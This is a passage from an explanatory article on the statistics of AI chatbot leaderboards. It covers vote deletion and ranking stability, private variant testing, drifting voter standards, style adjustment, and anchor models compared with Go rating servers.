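Here the results followed the assumed win probabilities, so the order was wrong because there was too little evidence about some of the gaps. More votes will correct the order as long as a chain of battles connects all the models, with wins in both directions. But errors grow along the chain. If four links connect an old model to a new one, and each consists of 1,000 battles between equal models, the standard error is 11 points per link and 22 points for the whole chain. With 10,000 battles per link, the standard error for the whole chain is 7 points.

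Models are retired often enough for this to matter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 243 public models and found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although Arena officially listed only 47 models as retired. This had happened to 80 percent of proprietary models and 88 to 89 percent of open ones. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models explicitly.

### Taking a model's votes away

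Deleting a model and all its votes is a harsher test than retiring it. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) ran this test on a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. They estimated which model had the most influence on the overall ranking, removed it and fitted the scores again.

The removal took out 6.2 percent of the votes. Of the 63 remaining models, 28 changed places, one of them by ten, and there were five changes in the top ten. The overall order changed little, though. Its rank correlation with the original order fell by only 0.03, which means about 29 of the 1,953 pairs of models, or 1.5 percent, changed order.

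Both descriptions are correct, because where many models have nearly the same score, a change of a few points can move one past several others. The models in this dataset averaged about 1,800 votes each, which gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the order of models with similar scores was uncertain even before any model was removed. Removing the same number of votes at random, instead of one model's votes, would show how much of the reordering came from having fewer votes and how much came from the removed model's unusual results.

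Huang and colleagues found that even fewer votes could change first place in the same Arena dataset. Deleting two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview. GPT-4-1106-preview had unexpectedly lost both, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting three votes was enough to replace one of the top five models.

The table's column on first place comes from Huang and colleagues, and its last three columns come from Oyarhoseini and colleagues. MT-Bench is a set of 80 prepared questions on which experts compared six models. The sports data are there for comparison.

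| Data | Votes or games | Deletions needed to change first place | Share lost with the most influential player | Players that moved | Largest move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.5% | 27 | 13 places |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 24.1% | 2 | 2 places |
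| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 30.3% | 0 | – |

Huang and colleagues think MT-Bench was the most robust because of its expert voters and carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but a table of six models also has far fewer near-ties than one of 64.

Two votes can't change a score by much. For a model with 5,000 votes, deleting one loss in a battle it had a 90 percent chance of winning raises its score by roughly 0.15 points. The two GPT-4 versions must have had nearly equal scores, and it would have been unwise to call either one better, with or without the two votes.

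Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five deletions to change first place in the same data, compared with two in the other study. They also tried adding votes, which is closer to what happens when a model enters. Nine extra battles were enough to change first place, even though they had the higher-rated model win every one.

They then set a stricter condition, which is natural because Arena publishes margins of error. The lower model's whole confidence interval had to end up above the higher model's. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place, this took 19 deletions instead of two. Across all the datasets, it took about 13 times as many changes as reversing the order alone.

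Nineteen is still very few out of 57,477. But 19 deletions could not separate two models with an average number of votes. They would change the gap by less than 10 points, and the two margins add up to more than 30, so at least one of the models probably had far fewer votes than average. Arena's current minimum of 1,000 votes helps in such cases.

These searches are designed to find the most damaging votes, so they don't show how often rankings change by accident. The results are still a reason to ignore the order of models whose scores are within a few points of each other, but a handful of votes won't overturn a 50-point lead.

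### Newcomers that start too high

A model can start with too high a score if its developer tests several variants privately and releases the best one, just as a Go player can enter at too high a rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and ten from Google between January and March.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two estimates of the gain, both far above Arena's figure of about 11 points. In a summary, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. These can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants can't reduce the expected gain.

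In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena makes a fair objection to the simulation. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points requires a standard deviation of about 27. With 3,000 votes per variant, chance alone gives a standard deviation of only about 6, so most of the spread the simulation assumes must come from real differences between the variants.

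If the variants really differ in strength, most of the gain is real too. Suppose their true strengths have a standard deviation of 26 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 6. The highest-scoring of 20 variants would score about 50 points above their average. About 3 of those points would be luck, and the other 47 would reflect voters' real preference for that variant.

So Arena is right that selection by itself inflates scores only slightly. The critics still have a point about fairness, because a developer that can test 27 variants on Arena's voters will find one that suits those voters better than another developer's single attempt would. That variant has a higher true win rate on Arena, so new votes won't remove the advantage. It may or may not be better for other purposes.

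The critics also tried private testing themselves. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between the two entries. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and 17 points is about the difference to expect by chance when each score has a margin of about 20 points either way.

Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097. That 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it may well reflect a real difference. Neither experiment supports a gain of 100 points, but both show how many places a model can gain while it has few votes.

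Private variants are near-copies of the released model, and they can also affect the pool because Arena's fit includes battles with unlisted models. Suppose a released model is 35 points better than each of its 27 private variants but beats them as if it were 42 points better, in line with the figure of 1.19 from Bakshi and colleagues. In a pool of about 450 models, this would add only 0.4 points to the released model's score.

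A lucky first score also distorts other models' scores less than an inflated rank distorts other players' ratings in Go. The Go player loses the surplus points to opponents, who then carry them into games with other people. On Arena, the error stays in the newcomer's own score. If a new model happens to win 2 percentage points too often against everyone, its score comes out about 14 points too high, and the gaps between its opponents don't change.

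An overrated Go player loses the surplus points by playing more games, and so does an overrated model, as long as it stays in the arena. If a model's score was 14 points too high after 3,000 test votes and the model retired after another 3,000, its score would permanently remain about 7 points too high.

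## Do arena scores change when voters and prompts change?

A frozen model stays the same, but the voters and their prompts change. In 2023 and 2024, Arena's voters had four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, it's a tie, or both are bad. A vote for one answer is a *relative* verdict, because the voter compares the two answers with each other, while "both are bad" is an *absolute* verdict, because the voter compares them with some standard of what is good enough. If that standard rises, two unchanged models can get more "both are bad" votes even though people still prefer the same one.

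### Following pairs of frozen models

A model may get worse verdicts than it did a year ago because its developer changed it, its opponents improved or voters became stricter. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) largely rules out the first two explanations by comparing early and late votes on the same pair of frozen models, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0613 and Anthropic's claude-2.0. If the verdicts on such a pair change, the cause must be the voters, the prompts or the way the site and the companies run the models.

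The analysis used Arena's public log of 1,795,852 anonymous battles from May 2023 to 14 August 2024. A model counted as frozen if it had a dated version name or a single published set of weights. Excluding 23 names that could refer to a changing model left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). The share averaged 17.1 percent over the whole period. Most pairs met for only a few months, so the trend comes from many overlapping pairs rather than one group followed throughout.

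Fourteen pairs met at least 50 times both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. The share rose in every pair, and overall it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month.

In the last week of the log, on 7 August 2024, the site's traffic jumped by nearly a third, and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped too. Without that week, the trend is 1.56 points a month.

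Across all battles, the share rose only from 19.4 percent in May 2023 to 20.6 percent in August 2024. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against one from May 2023, but voters also judged answers more harshly, which roughly offset the improvement.

### Did people still prefer the same model?

The extra "both are bad" votes replaced *decisive* votes, meaning votes for one of the two answers. Ordinary ties stayed at about 19 percent.

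In 2024 the stronger model of a pair won 66.5 percent of the decisive votes, and that share had a trend of 0.00 percentage points a month. Chen and colleagues defined the stronger model by its Bradley–Terry rating over the whole period and used only pairs at least 20 rating points apart. Their 95 percent interval allows a change of 1.9 percentage points in either direction over the 7.4 months of data from 2024. For a pair near the average, that is about 15 rating points, so the gap could still have changed modestly.

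During the first months, the share fell to 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 on it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 percentage points below. If the stronger model won 70 percent of decisive votes in May 2023 and 65 percent after December, its lead based on those votes alone would shrink from 147 rating points to 108, even though neither model had changed.

If that fall is real, it may have affected scores more than the rise in "both are bad" votes did. But only 8 percent of the votes on frozen pairs date from 2023, and they cover a small set of early models. The comparison also depends on a single month, May 2023, when the figure could have been high by chance. Early voters may have been better at telling models apart, but there are too few votes from 2023 to be sure.

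### Prompts, servers and page design

The table gives the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes for different parts of the data, in percentage points.

| Votes compared | Rise per month | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Same, adjusted for prompt language, topic and difficulty | 1.63 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up messages | 1.30 | 0.17 |
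| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 | 0.16 |

Harder prompts are the most obvious alternative explanation. The log has no prompt text, but it has seven difficulty tags that a language model assigned to every prompt using the same written criteria. Adjusting for these tags barely changes the trend. The tags are coarse, though, so two prompts tagged "complex" may differ a lot in difficulty.

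The closest test to one with the same prompts uses 115,020 votes on prompts that people often repeated. It gives a similar rise of 1.61 points a month, but the standard error is 0.96, so the true figure could be zero. Chen and colleagues also calculated that prompts would have to explain 23 percent of the variation in votes to remove the rise, if unmeasured differences between prompts were as closely related to the trend as the measured ones. The measured features explain 2 percent. Prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, though they could account for some of it.

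A frozen model can also behave differently if the company running it changes its hidden instructions or limits the length of its answers. Only eight of the 40 models checked passed as stable in answer length. After adjustment for the opponent and the prompt's length and language, Llama 3 70B's answers grew by 5.9 percent a month, while those of gpt-4-0125-preview shrank by 4.0 percent. Pairs of stable models show a trend about two-thirds as large as the main one, so such changes may explain part of the main trend. But these pairs also differ from the rest in other ways, including which months they cover.

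The battle page changed 56 times. Comparing only votes cast between one change and the next gives a rise of 1.03 points a month, while using only the eleven largest changes as boundaries gives 2.61. The size of the trend depends on this choice, but both estimates are well above zero.

### Stricter voters, and stricter newcomers

The share of "both are bad" votes could rise without anyone changing their mind, for example if enthusiasts voted first and sceptics arrived later. Chen and colleagues tested this by following 24,508 voters over at least a month each. Within the same voter, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. In a smaller group who judged the same pair again more than a month later, it rose by 2.30 points a month, with a standard error of 0.68.

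Later newcomers were also stricter than earlier ones. Among voters' first recorded votes, the share rose by 1.25 points for each month later that the voter arrived. With no earlier votes on record, these voters probably brought higher expectations from other AI products. Seeing a strong model in one battle didn't make a voter harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise slowly with experience.

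These tests identify voters by network address. A household or an office may share one address, and one person may vote from several. If a different, stricter person at the same office votes in the spring, it looks as if one voter has become stricter. This weakens the claim that individuals changed, but the rise on frozen pairs doesn't depend on that claim.

Of 18 frozen models with enough votes, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. The average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Someone tracking each model separately would conclude that 17 had got worse.

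Chen and colleagues then estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include a given model and subtracted it from that model's results, which reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month. A leaderboard could use such a reference set to correct its absolute verdicts. But the correction can't separate the effect of stricter voters from that of harder prompts, because both would affect all models.

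All these results come from one website, whose visitors chose to spend time comparing chatbots, and the data end in August 2024. The trend can't simply be extended, because at 1.71 points a month, a pair at 23 percent that August would have reached nearly 70 percent by November 2026. Chen and colleagues leave open whether standards kept rising at that pace or levelled off.

### How "both are bad" shrinks a gap

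Arena's scores don't distinguish two bad answers from two equally good ones. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces code from Arena's own notebook that counts "both are bad" votes as ordinary ties, so each model gets half a win when a voter rejects both answers. LMArena's announcement of its newer ranking software listed several changes of method, but none to this rule.

As an illustration, take a pair in which the stronger model always wins 70 percent of the decisive votes, and leave out ordinary ties. If b is the share of "both are bad" votes, the stronger model's average score is

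0.7 × (1 − b) + 0.5 × b = 0.7 − 0.2b

| "Both are bad" votes | Stronger model's average score | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.700 | 147 |
| 15.5% | 0.669 | 122 |
| 23.3% | 0.653 | 110 |

The rise seen in the fourteen pairs would shrink the gap by 12 points, even if the models and which one people prefer stayed the same. If ordinary ties make up another 19 percent of votes, the gap shrinks from 93 points to 82.

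The smaller gap correctly predicts the average score that Arena will record if each rejected pair counts as half a win for each model. But each point now represents a slightly larger difference in preference than before, so the spacing of the scale has drifted.

The effect is small for most pairs. Half of the votes were on pairs that met over 2.1 months or less, and in 2.1 months the gap in the illustration would shrink by 5 or 6 points. Arena's fit then averages the early and late votes. The effect can be larger for pairs that met over a longer period. The rise was slower for pairs judged over at least six months, at 1.10 points a month, but a year at that rate would reduce the gap from 122 points to 102.

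The effect of the rule also depends on how strong the models in a pair are. "Both are bad" made up 20.4 percent of votes in the weakest third of pairs and 14.5 percent in the strongest third. The same 70 percent preference would therefore give a gap of 115 points among weak models and 124 among strong ones, again assuming no ordinary ties.

The order of the models hardly depends on any of this. When Chen and colleagues left out all ties, the ratings correlated at 0.999 with those that counted ties as half a win. But a correlation doesn't measure changes in spread. If every gap between ratings shrank by 10 percent, the old and new ratings would still correlate at exactly 1.

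*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) criticises the Elo approach for not accounting for ties. In a model with a separate parameter for how often ties occur, the extra "both are bad" votes could change that parameter and leave the gap at 147 points.

### Do draws mean that two models are equal?

Counting a draw as half a win pulls two models' scores together, which makes sense if draws occur mainly between equally good models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found little sign of that pattern in 106,000 Arena battles between text models. Draws were slightly rarer in the tenth of battles with the largest rating gaps, but otherwise the size of the gap made almost no difference to the chance of a draw.

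Draws depended more on the prompt. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If two models both correctly name the capital of France, the voter has little reason to choose between them.

They also replayed these battles and about 54,000 search and vision battles in order, predicting each result from ratings updated battle by battle. Leaving ratings unchanged after draws improved the predictions by 0.5 to 3.0 percent on average, depending on the rating system. On search battles, plain Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9 to 45.0 percent. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference, so updating on draws seems to have made these ratings slightly worse. Arena now fits all votes at once, and this test doesn't show how much its scores would improve if it left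 draws out.

Draws made up 30 to 40 percent of the votes that Tang and colleagues studied. In the log that Chen and colleagues used, ordinary ties and "both are bad" votes add up to 36 percent, so Tang and colleagues probably combined the two. If so, their result is harder to interpret, because an easy prompt that both models answer well and a hard one that both get wrong would count as the same kind of draw.

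Even so, different prompts can change the gap between two models' scores. Suppose the stronger model wins 70 percent of decisive votes and 35 percent of all votes are draws. It would then lead by 92 points. If people began asking only very easy questions and draws became 1.37 times as common, its lead would fall to 73 points.

### Harder prompts and forced choices

Prompts can also change which model wins. Arena classes 5.5 percent of its prompts as expert-level and reports that they separate models more sharply than the rest. Suppose a model scores 70 percent against a rival on expert prompts and 55 percent on all others. With expert prompts at 5.5 percent of the total, it would lead by 41 rating points. If experts used the site more and the share of expert prompts rose to 20 percent, the lead would grow to 56 points.

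A popular new product can change the mix of voters and prompts within weeks. In 2025 Google's image model nano-banana drew many people to the site who wanted to generate images. Arena then found requests for images among the prompts for its vision leaderboard, which ranks models that can read images but could not generate them in these battles. It removed those votes and soon afterwards began filtering similar requests out of the text leaderboard.

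Sometimes the site's rules determine who can vote. Video Arena used to run on the chat service Discord, where other users could vote on a video that someone had requested. After it moved to Arena's website, only the person who wrote the prompt could vote. That person knows what they wanted, while other users may just prefer the prettier clip.

In May 2026, Arena added votes from ordinary chats turned into battles. Arena says the prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder than the older ones and to involve more coding. Unlike the older votes, the new ones also include no ties, because Arena discards the battle if the user skips the vote.

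The lack of ties should widen rating gaps. In the earlier illustration, a pair that is 110 points apart on ordinary votes would be 147 points apart on votes without ties. If a quarter of the pair's votes came from converted chats, the combined gap would be 119 points. The real effect may be smaller, because some people who would have rejected both answers may now pick one almost at random instead of skipping.

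### Length and style

Voters' taste in writing can change as well. For Arena's style control, which adjusts scores for length and formatting, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measure the difference in length between answers A and B as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Length is counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and the difference between two answers is divided by their combined length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. Length had a much larger effect on votes than headers, bold text or lists.

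With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

Li and colleagues point out that this analysis is observational. An answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, which also makes it better, and adjusting for length then takes away points that the model deserved.

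Fitting a single length term to the whole history of votes can also cause drift. Suppose that in 2024 voters gave long-winded models an extra 0.3 in log-odds, and that by 2026 they no longer cared about length. With equal numbers of votes from both years, the fit would estimate an advantage of about 0.15, or 26 points. After adjusting for length, a long-winded model that battled only in 2024 would be rated 26 points too high, and one that battled only in 2026 would be rated 26 points too low.

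When models develop a new writing habit, any advantage it brings counts towards their scores until the fit includes that habit. Arena noticed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive, so it tested an extended adjustment that included the number of emojis and the tone of the answer.

The style adjustment may not carry over from one kind of task to another either. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it switched the search leaderboard to plain Bradley–Terry scores while it studied the problem. A model that writes long answers could therefore gain points for their length on one leaderboard, while Arena discounts length on another.

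## How can a leaderboard keep its scale steady?

Arena sets the level of its scores by holding one frozen model at a fixed value. Other rating systems use a set of anchors, numbered versions of the scale, or a comparison with human work. They could also ask people to judge the same older models in every period.

| Remedy | What it keeps steady | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed model | The overall level | A fault in that model moves every other score |
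| A set of anchors | The level, even if one anchor changes | More comparisons, and anchors wear out |
| Frozen pairs judged again in every period | The meaning of verdicts such as "both are bad" | Votes go to old models |
| Numbered versions | Comparability within a version | Breaks in the record |
| An outside standard | The link to something outside the pool | Hard to find and may not fit AI |

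### One fixed model

The Computer Go Server (CGOS), where Go programs play each other, fixes the rating of a weak program, GNU Go, at 1800, but the ratings of the strongest programs still drifted. In *CGOS rating has drifted a lot*, Coulom (2021) reported that a new version of the program Crazy Stone had a lower rating than the version from three years earlier, even though it beat that version almost every time.

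Coulom then connected a version with the same neural network and hardware as the old one. Yamashita (2021), in *CGOS source on github*, listed the old version at 4065 and the new one at 3618, so the new version was rated about 450 points lower despite having nearly the same strength.

Coulom thought this had happened because programs of middling strength had left. They used to beat GNU Go easily and lose easily to the neural-network programs, and the two rating gaps added up. Without them, the top programs' ratings depended directly on games against GNU Go and did not rise as high.

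Yamashita, who runs the server, also fixed a much stronger program, ELFv2, at 3670, raising its rating by 568 points. With the resulting gap between the two programs, GNU Go should beat ELFv2 in about one game in 47,000, so even a few games lost on time can distort the ratings. When Yamashita left out such games, 1.4 percent of the total, ELFv2's rating in a batch fit rose from 3686 to 4005. The old Crazy Stone still ranked above the much stronger new one, so games lost on time explained only part of the distortion.

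Arena's anchor is much closer to the top of its list. If the anchor is still Mixtral 8x7B at 1114, Gemini 4 Carbon should score about 92 percent against it, and hundreds of models lie between the two. In GDPval-AA v2.1, AI judges compare models' work on 220 tasks. It also has a single anchor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes at 1600.

### A set of anchors

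A change in one anchor does less damage when there are several. KGS, a Go server for human players, assigns each anchor player a rank, then shifts the whole scale so that the anchors' average calculated rank matches their average assigned rank. If one of 20 anchors improves by 100 points, everyone else falls by 5 points, instead of the 100 they would fall if that player were the only anchor.

KGS's *Anchors* explains that the server keeps its list of anchors secret. When people knew they were anchors, they played fewer rated games and chose days when they were playing well. A frozen AI model can't do this, but a developer who knows the anchors could train a new model to beat them.

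In *JP-TL-Bench*, Lin and Lensenmayer (2026) use anchors to compare AI translations between Japanese and English. They chose 20 models from nearly 200, with win rates spaced about 5 percentage points apart, and saved their translations of 70 texts. A new model translates the same texts, and an AI judge compares each translation with the 20 saved translations of that text. This takes 70 × 20 = 1,400 judgments and costs about $7.

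They fit a Bradley–Terry model to these judgments and the saved judgments between anchors. Each new model gets its own fit, so no newcomer can change another's score. The score is

10 / (1 + e^(m − s))

where s is the model's fitted strength and m is the average strength of the anchors and the new model together.

This scale has little room left at the top. In translation into Japanese, Gemini 3 Pro Preview won 97.5 percent of its comparisons and Gemini 3 Flash Preview won 97.3 percent, a difference of about one win in 680 comparisons each. Both scored 9.99. DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus scored 9.94, and that 0.05 gap would be roughly 300 points on Arena's scale. The same gap between 5.00 and 5.05 would be only 3 or 4 points.

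The 1,400 judgments also provide less evidence than 1,400 independent votes because they all concern the same 70 translations. A model that misreads one text can lose 20 comparisons at once.

Some scales need two fixed points. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, so it has no win rate to define the size of a point. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If new data made the estimated gap between these two models 10 percent larger, a model at 170 would drop to about 168 even if its own results stayed the same. Epoch AI plans to keep the two values roughly as they are but may revisit them, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*.

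### Which models make good anchors?

The best model is a poor choice of anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 models on 750 prompts. They had an AI judge compare every pair of models to produce a reference ranking, then calculated what the ranking would have been if the judge had compared each model only with one anchor.

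With DeepSeek V3 as the judge and Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, about 5 of the 231 pairs of models were ordered differently from the reference. With o3, the strongest model, as the anchor, about 21 pairs were. The weakest models also made poor anchors, while those in the middle generally did best.

When o3 was the anchor, the model all the others were compared with, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts don't show how the other 21 compare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if their verdicts against the anchor differ. On average, 45 percent of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61 percent with o3 Mini.

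If one model does better than another on 55 percent of the informative prompts, detecting the difference reliably takes 617 such prompts. That means 1,372 prompts in total with o3 as the anchor, or 1,012 with o3 Mini, and the benchmark has only 750. Using several anchors helped, but on average it helped less than replacing o3 with a randomly chosen model.

A leaderboard can test possible anchors in a small trial before choosing one. Ten prompts and at least three models were enough to predict fairly well which anchors would be informative.

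These results are about how accurate a ranking is at one moment. Keeping the scale steady also requires using the same anchors for years, but a model in the middle of the pool today will be near the bottom later.

### Why anchors wear out

An anchor gives the most information about models of similar strength. The table applies the formula for the standard error from games between pools to 1,000 votes between a new model and the anchor, assuming no ties.

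| New model's win rate | Gap in points | Standard error | Votes needed for an error of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 11 | 1,000 |
| 75% | 191 | 13 | 1,300 |
| 90% | 382 | 18 | 2,800 |
| 99% | 798 | 55 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 174 | 250,000 |

At a 99 percent win rate, the estimated rating gap depends on about ten losses per 1,000 votes. More votes reduce random error but don't remove voters' mistakes. If one voter in a hundred clicks the wrong button, a true gap of 1,200 points looks like about 780.

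The best scores on Text Arena have risen by about 140 points a year. At that pace, a model level with today's leaders would lose 99 percent of its games against the leaders of between five and six years from now, and a model from the middle of the table would reach that point sooner. This is slow enough to plan for, provided the models in between stay in the pool.

### A drift check

Anyone with dated votes can check whether a scale has moved. Exam boards have the same problem when two groups take different tests. One of the designs in *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) gives both groups a shared anchor test. On a leaderboard, frozen models can play that part:

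1. Before looking at any scores, choose at least five frozen models with many votes in both periods.
2. Fit each period's votes separately, using the same method and the same rule for the overall level.
3. Subtract each anchor's score in the first period from its score in the second.
4. Take the median of these shifts, and set aside any anchor that is far from it.

For example:

| Anchor | First period | Second period | Shift | Distance from median |
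| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1150 | 1138 | −12 | −2 |
| B | 1210 | 1201 | −9 | +1 |
| C | 1265 | 1254 | −11 | −1 |
| D | 1320 | 1310 | −10 | 0 |
| E | 1380 | 1405 | +25 | +35 |

The median shift is −10, so a new model with 1400 points in the second period would have about 1410 on the first period's scale. The average shift is −3.4 because E raises it, and without E it is −10.5.

The company that hosts E may have updated it, E may suit the newer prompts better, or the shift may be due to chance. With 1,000 votes per period against equal opponents, each shift has a standard error of about 16 points, and at least one of five unchanged anchors would be off by at least 35 points in roughly one check in nine. With 10,000 votes per period, the standard error is 5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. E can stay on the leaderboard with a separate entry for each period, but it should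 no longer help set the level.

If the shifts were −12, −11, −10, +24 and +25, the median would still be −10. But there would be no good reason to trust three anchors over the other two, and the check would have failed.

The median shift can also miss a change in the difference in skill that one point represents. If anchors at 1100, 1200, 1300, 1400 and 1500 shift by −20, −10, 0, +10 and +20, the median shift is zero, although every gap between anchors has grown by 10 percent. Plotting the shifts against the scores would show this.

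A change that affects all the anchors equally is harder to detect. If voters tire of a writing style that all five share, each may lose 10 points to newer models. The check would then add the points back, as if the scale had moved. Anchors from different companies and years make this error less likely.

### Replacing anchors in stages

An operator should add new anchors while the old ones are still useful. Suppose a leaderboard has 20 anchors and replaces four each year. The four new ones first compete alongside all 20, so the fit can place them on the existing scale. The operator then fixes their scores and retires the four oldest anchors, leaving 16 to link one year's scale to the next.

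If each of the 16 has 1,000 votes a year against equal opponents, their average shift has a standard error of about 4 points. After nine replacements, independent errors add up to roughly

4 × √9 = 12 points

If every replacement is wrong by 4 points in the same direction, the total error is 36 points. This could happen if the operator chooses new anchors partly because they scored well, since some of those scores will be high by luck. The operator can avoid this by choosing the anchors first and then scoring them with fresh votes.

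It also helps to bring back a few of the original anchors every few years and compare them directly with the current ones. This is easiest with open-weight models, because operators can keep a copy. The old models will give less precise results, but comparing with them directly avoids the errors that accumulate over successive replacements.

A single shared program was not enough to repair the CGOS ratings. Yamashita refitted them with the old and new Crazy Stone entries treated as one program. The combined entry was rated 3778, but the rating of Zen, another old program, fell only from 3999 to 3968. Coulom concluded that this had not fixed anything, because the Elo model fitted these games too badly.

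### Judging old models again

Anchor models in ordinary battles still answer new prompts. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift in "both are bad" votes by using frozen pairs, and they suggest a stricter test in which people judge the same saved answers to the same prompts in every period. Any change in the verdicts would then have to come from the voters or the way the site presents the answers.

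They also suggest asking voters separately which answer is better and whether each answer is acceptable. A leaderboard could then publish both the raw acceptance rate and one adjusted for drift. The raw rate remains useful because people's needs may really have grown.

Suppose Arena collected 400 votes a month on each of 50 saved pairs of answers. That would be 20,000 votes, about 9 percent of its monthly average so far. If about 20 percent of them were "both are bad", the change in that share from one month to the next would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the rise of 1.7 points a month in the older data. However, people may judge answers to other people's prompts differently from answers to their own.

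### Numbered versions

When an operator has to change the anchors, the judge or the formula, readers can use a version number to see which scores are comparable. Lin and Lensenmayer use three levels. A patch, such as 1.0.1, corrects data without changing the anchors, and scores remain comparable. A minor version, such as 1.1, may change some anchors while keeping the scale roughly the same. A major version, such as 2.0, starts a new scale. "Roughly" is too vague to be much use, and a measured shift in points would be better.

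M-GATE, a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, has more detailed rules. It uses three AI judges instead of battles, and they score how much of a sentence's meaning survives translation into another language and back. When a developer withdraws a judge, the rules in *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) call for a successor from the same company, which must first agree well enough with the remaining judges and with human annotators.

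The new panel then rescores all the saved translations, or a sample large enough to measure the difference between panels. All models on one version of the leaderboard have scores from the same panel. Scores from earlier panels stay unchanged under their old version number.

M-GATE never removes a model. By default it shows models released in the last 12 months, and a filter shows the rest. Half of the 100 translation sentences form a fixed "hard" subset, and a new subset would get its own label.

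Because M-GATE saves the translations, a new panel can judge a model that no longer runs anywhere. If Arena has kept models' answers from 2023, it could ask today's voters to judge them, even though it can't ask the 2023 voters about newer models.

Fixed questions can also cause drift. M-GATE's test sentences are private, but they have to be sent to the companies whose models are being tested, and some of those companies don't promise to keep them out of training data. If later models learn from the sentences, their scores may rise more than their ability. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge the risk but note that the sentences alone don't reveal the correct answers.

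### Is there an outside standard?

Go players can test the spacing of a rating scale with handicap stones, while the overall level of European ratings depends on declared ranks. No AI leaderboard seems to have an equivalent of the stones.

GDPval-AA comes closest to having an outside reference for the level of its scale. Its tasks come from *GDPval*, a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, in which human experts choose between outputs. In June 2026, version 2 set the work of human experts at about 1000 points, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Finished work doesn't change, so later models can be compared with the same human work.

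But AI judges now compare the outputs, and changing the judges could change a model's apparent gap from human work. Like any other anchor, human work also becomes less useful as models move far ahead of it, and the best models may already have done so. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866. If human work is still at about 1000 in this version, Claude should lose to it on only one or two of the 220 tasks. One direct comparison per task would then measure the gap with a standard error of about 140 points.

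*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places several levels of human ability on Epoch's scale, but calls a single axis for people and AI "arguably quite objectionable". Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so a model can't equal a given group of people at everything. The paper therefore tries scoring four skills separately.

Extra attempts might be a closer equivalent of handicap stones. If a weaker model needs four attempts, with a judge picking the best, to match one rated 100 points higher, then similar models 100 points apart should also need four attempts a year later. But extra attempts help most when a model's answers vary a lot, so two models with the same score could need different handicaps. A Go stone, by contrast, has roughly the same value for all players of a given strength.

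### What should a leaderboard publish?

Outsiders need to know each anchor model's name, exact version and fixed score, and which company runs it. If the anchors have to stay secret, as on KGS, the operator can publish their shifts without naming them and reveal the names when it retires them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also recommend reporting how informative an anchor is.

For scores from AI judges, Lin and Lensenmayer's checklist includes the anchor set's version, the judge and its prompt, the settings of the judge and the tested model, any filtering of the results, and, where possible, the raw comparisons.

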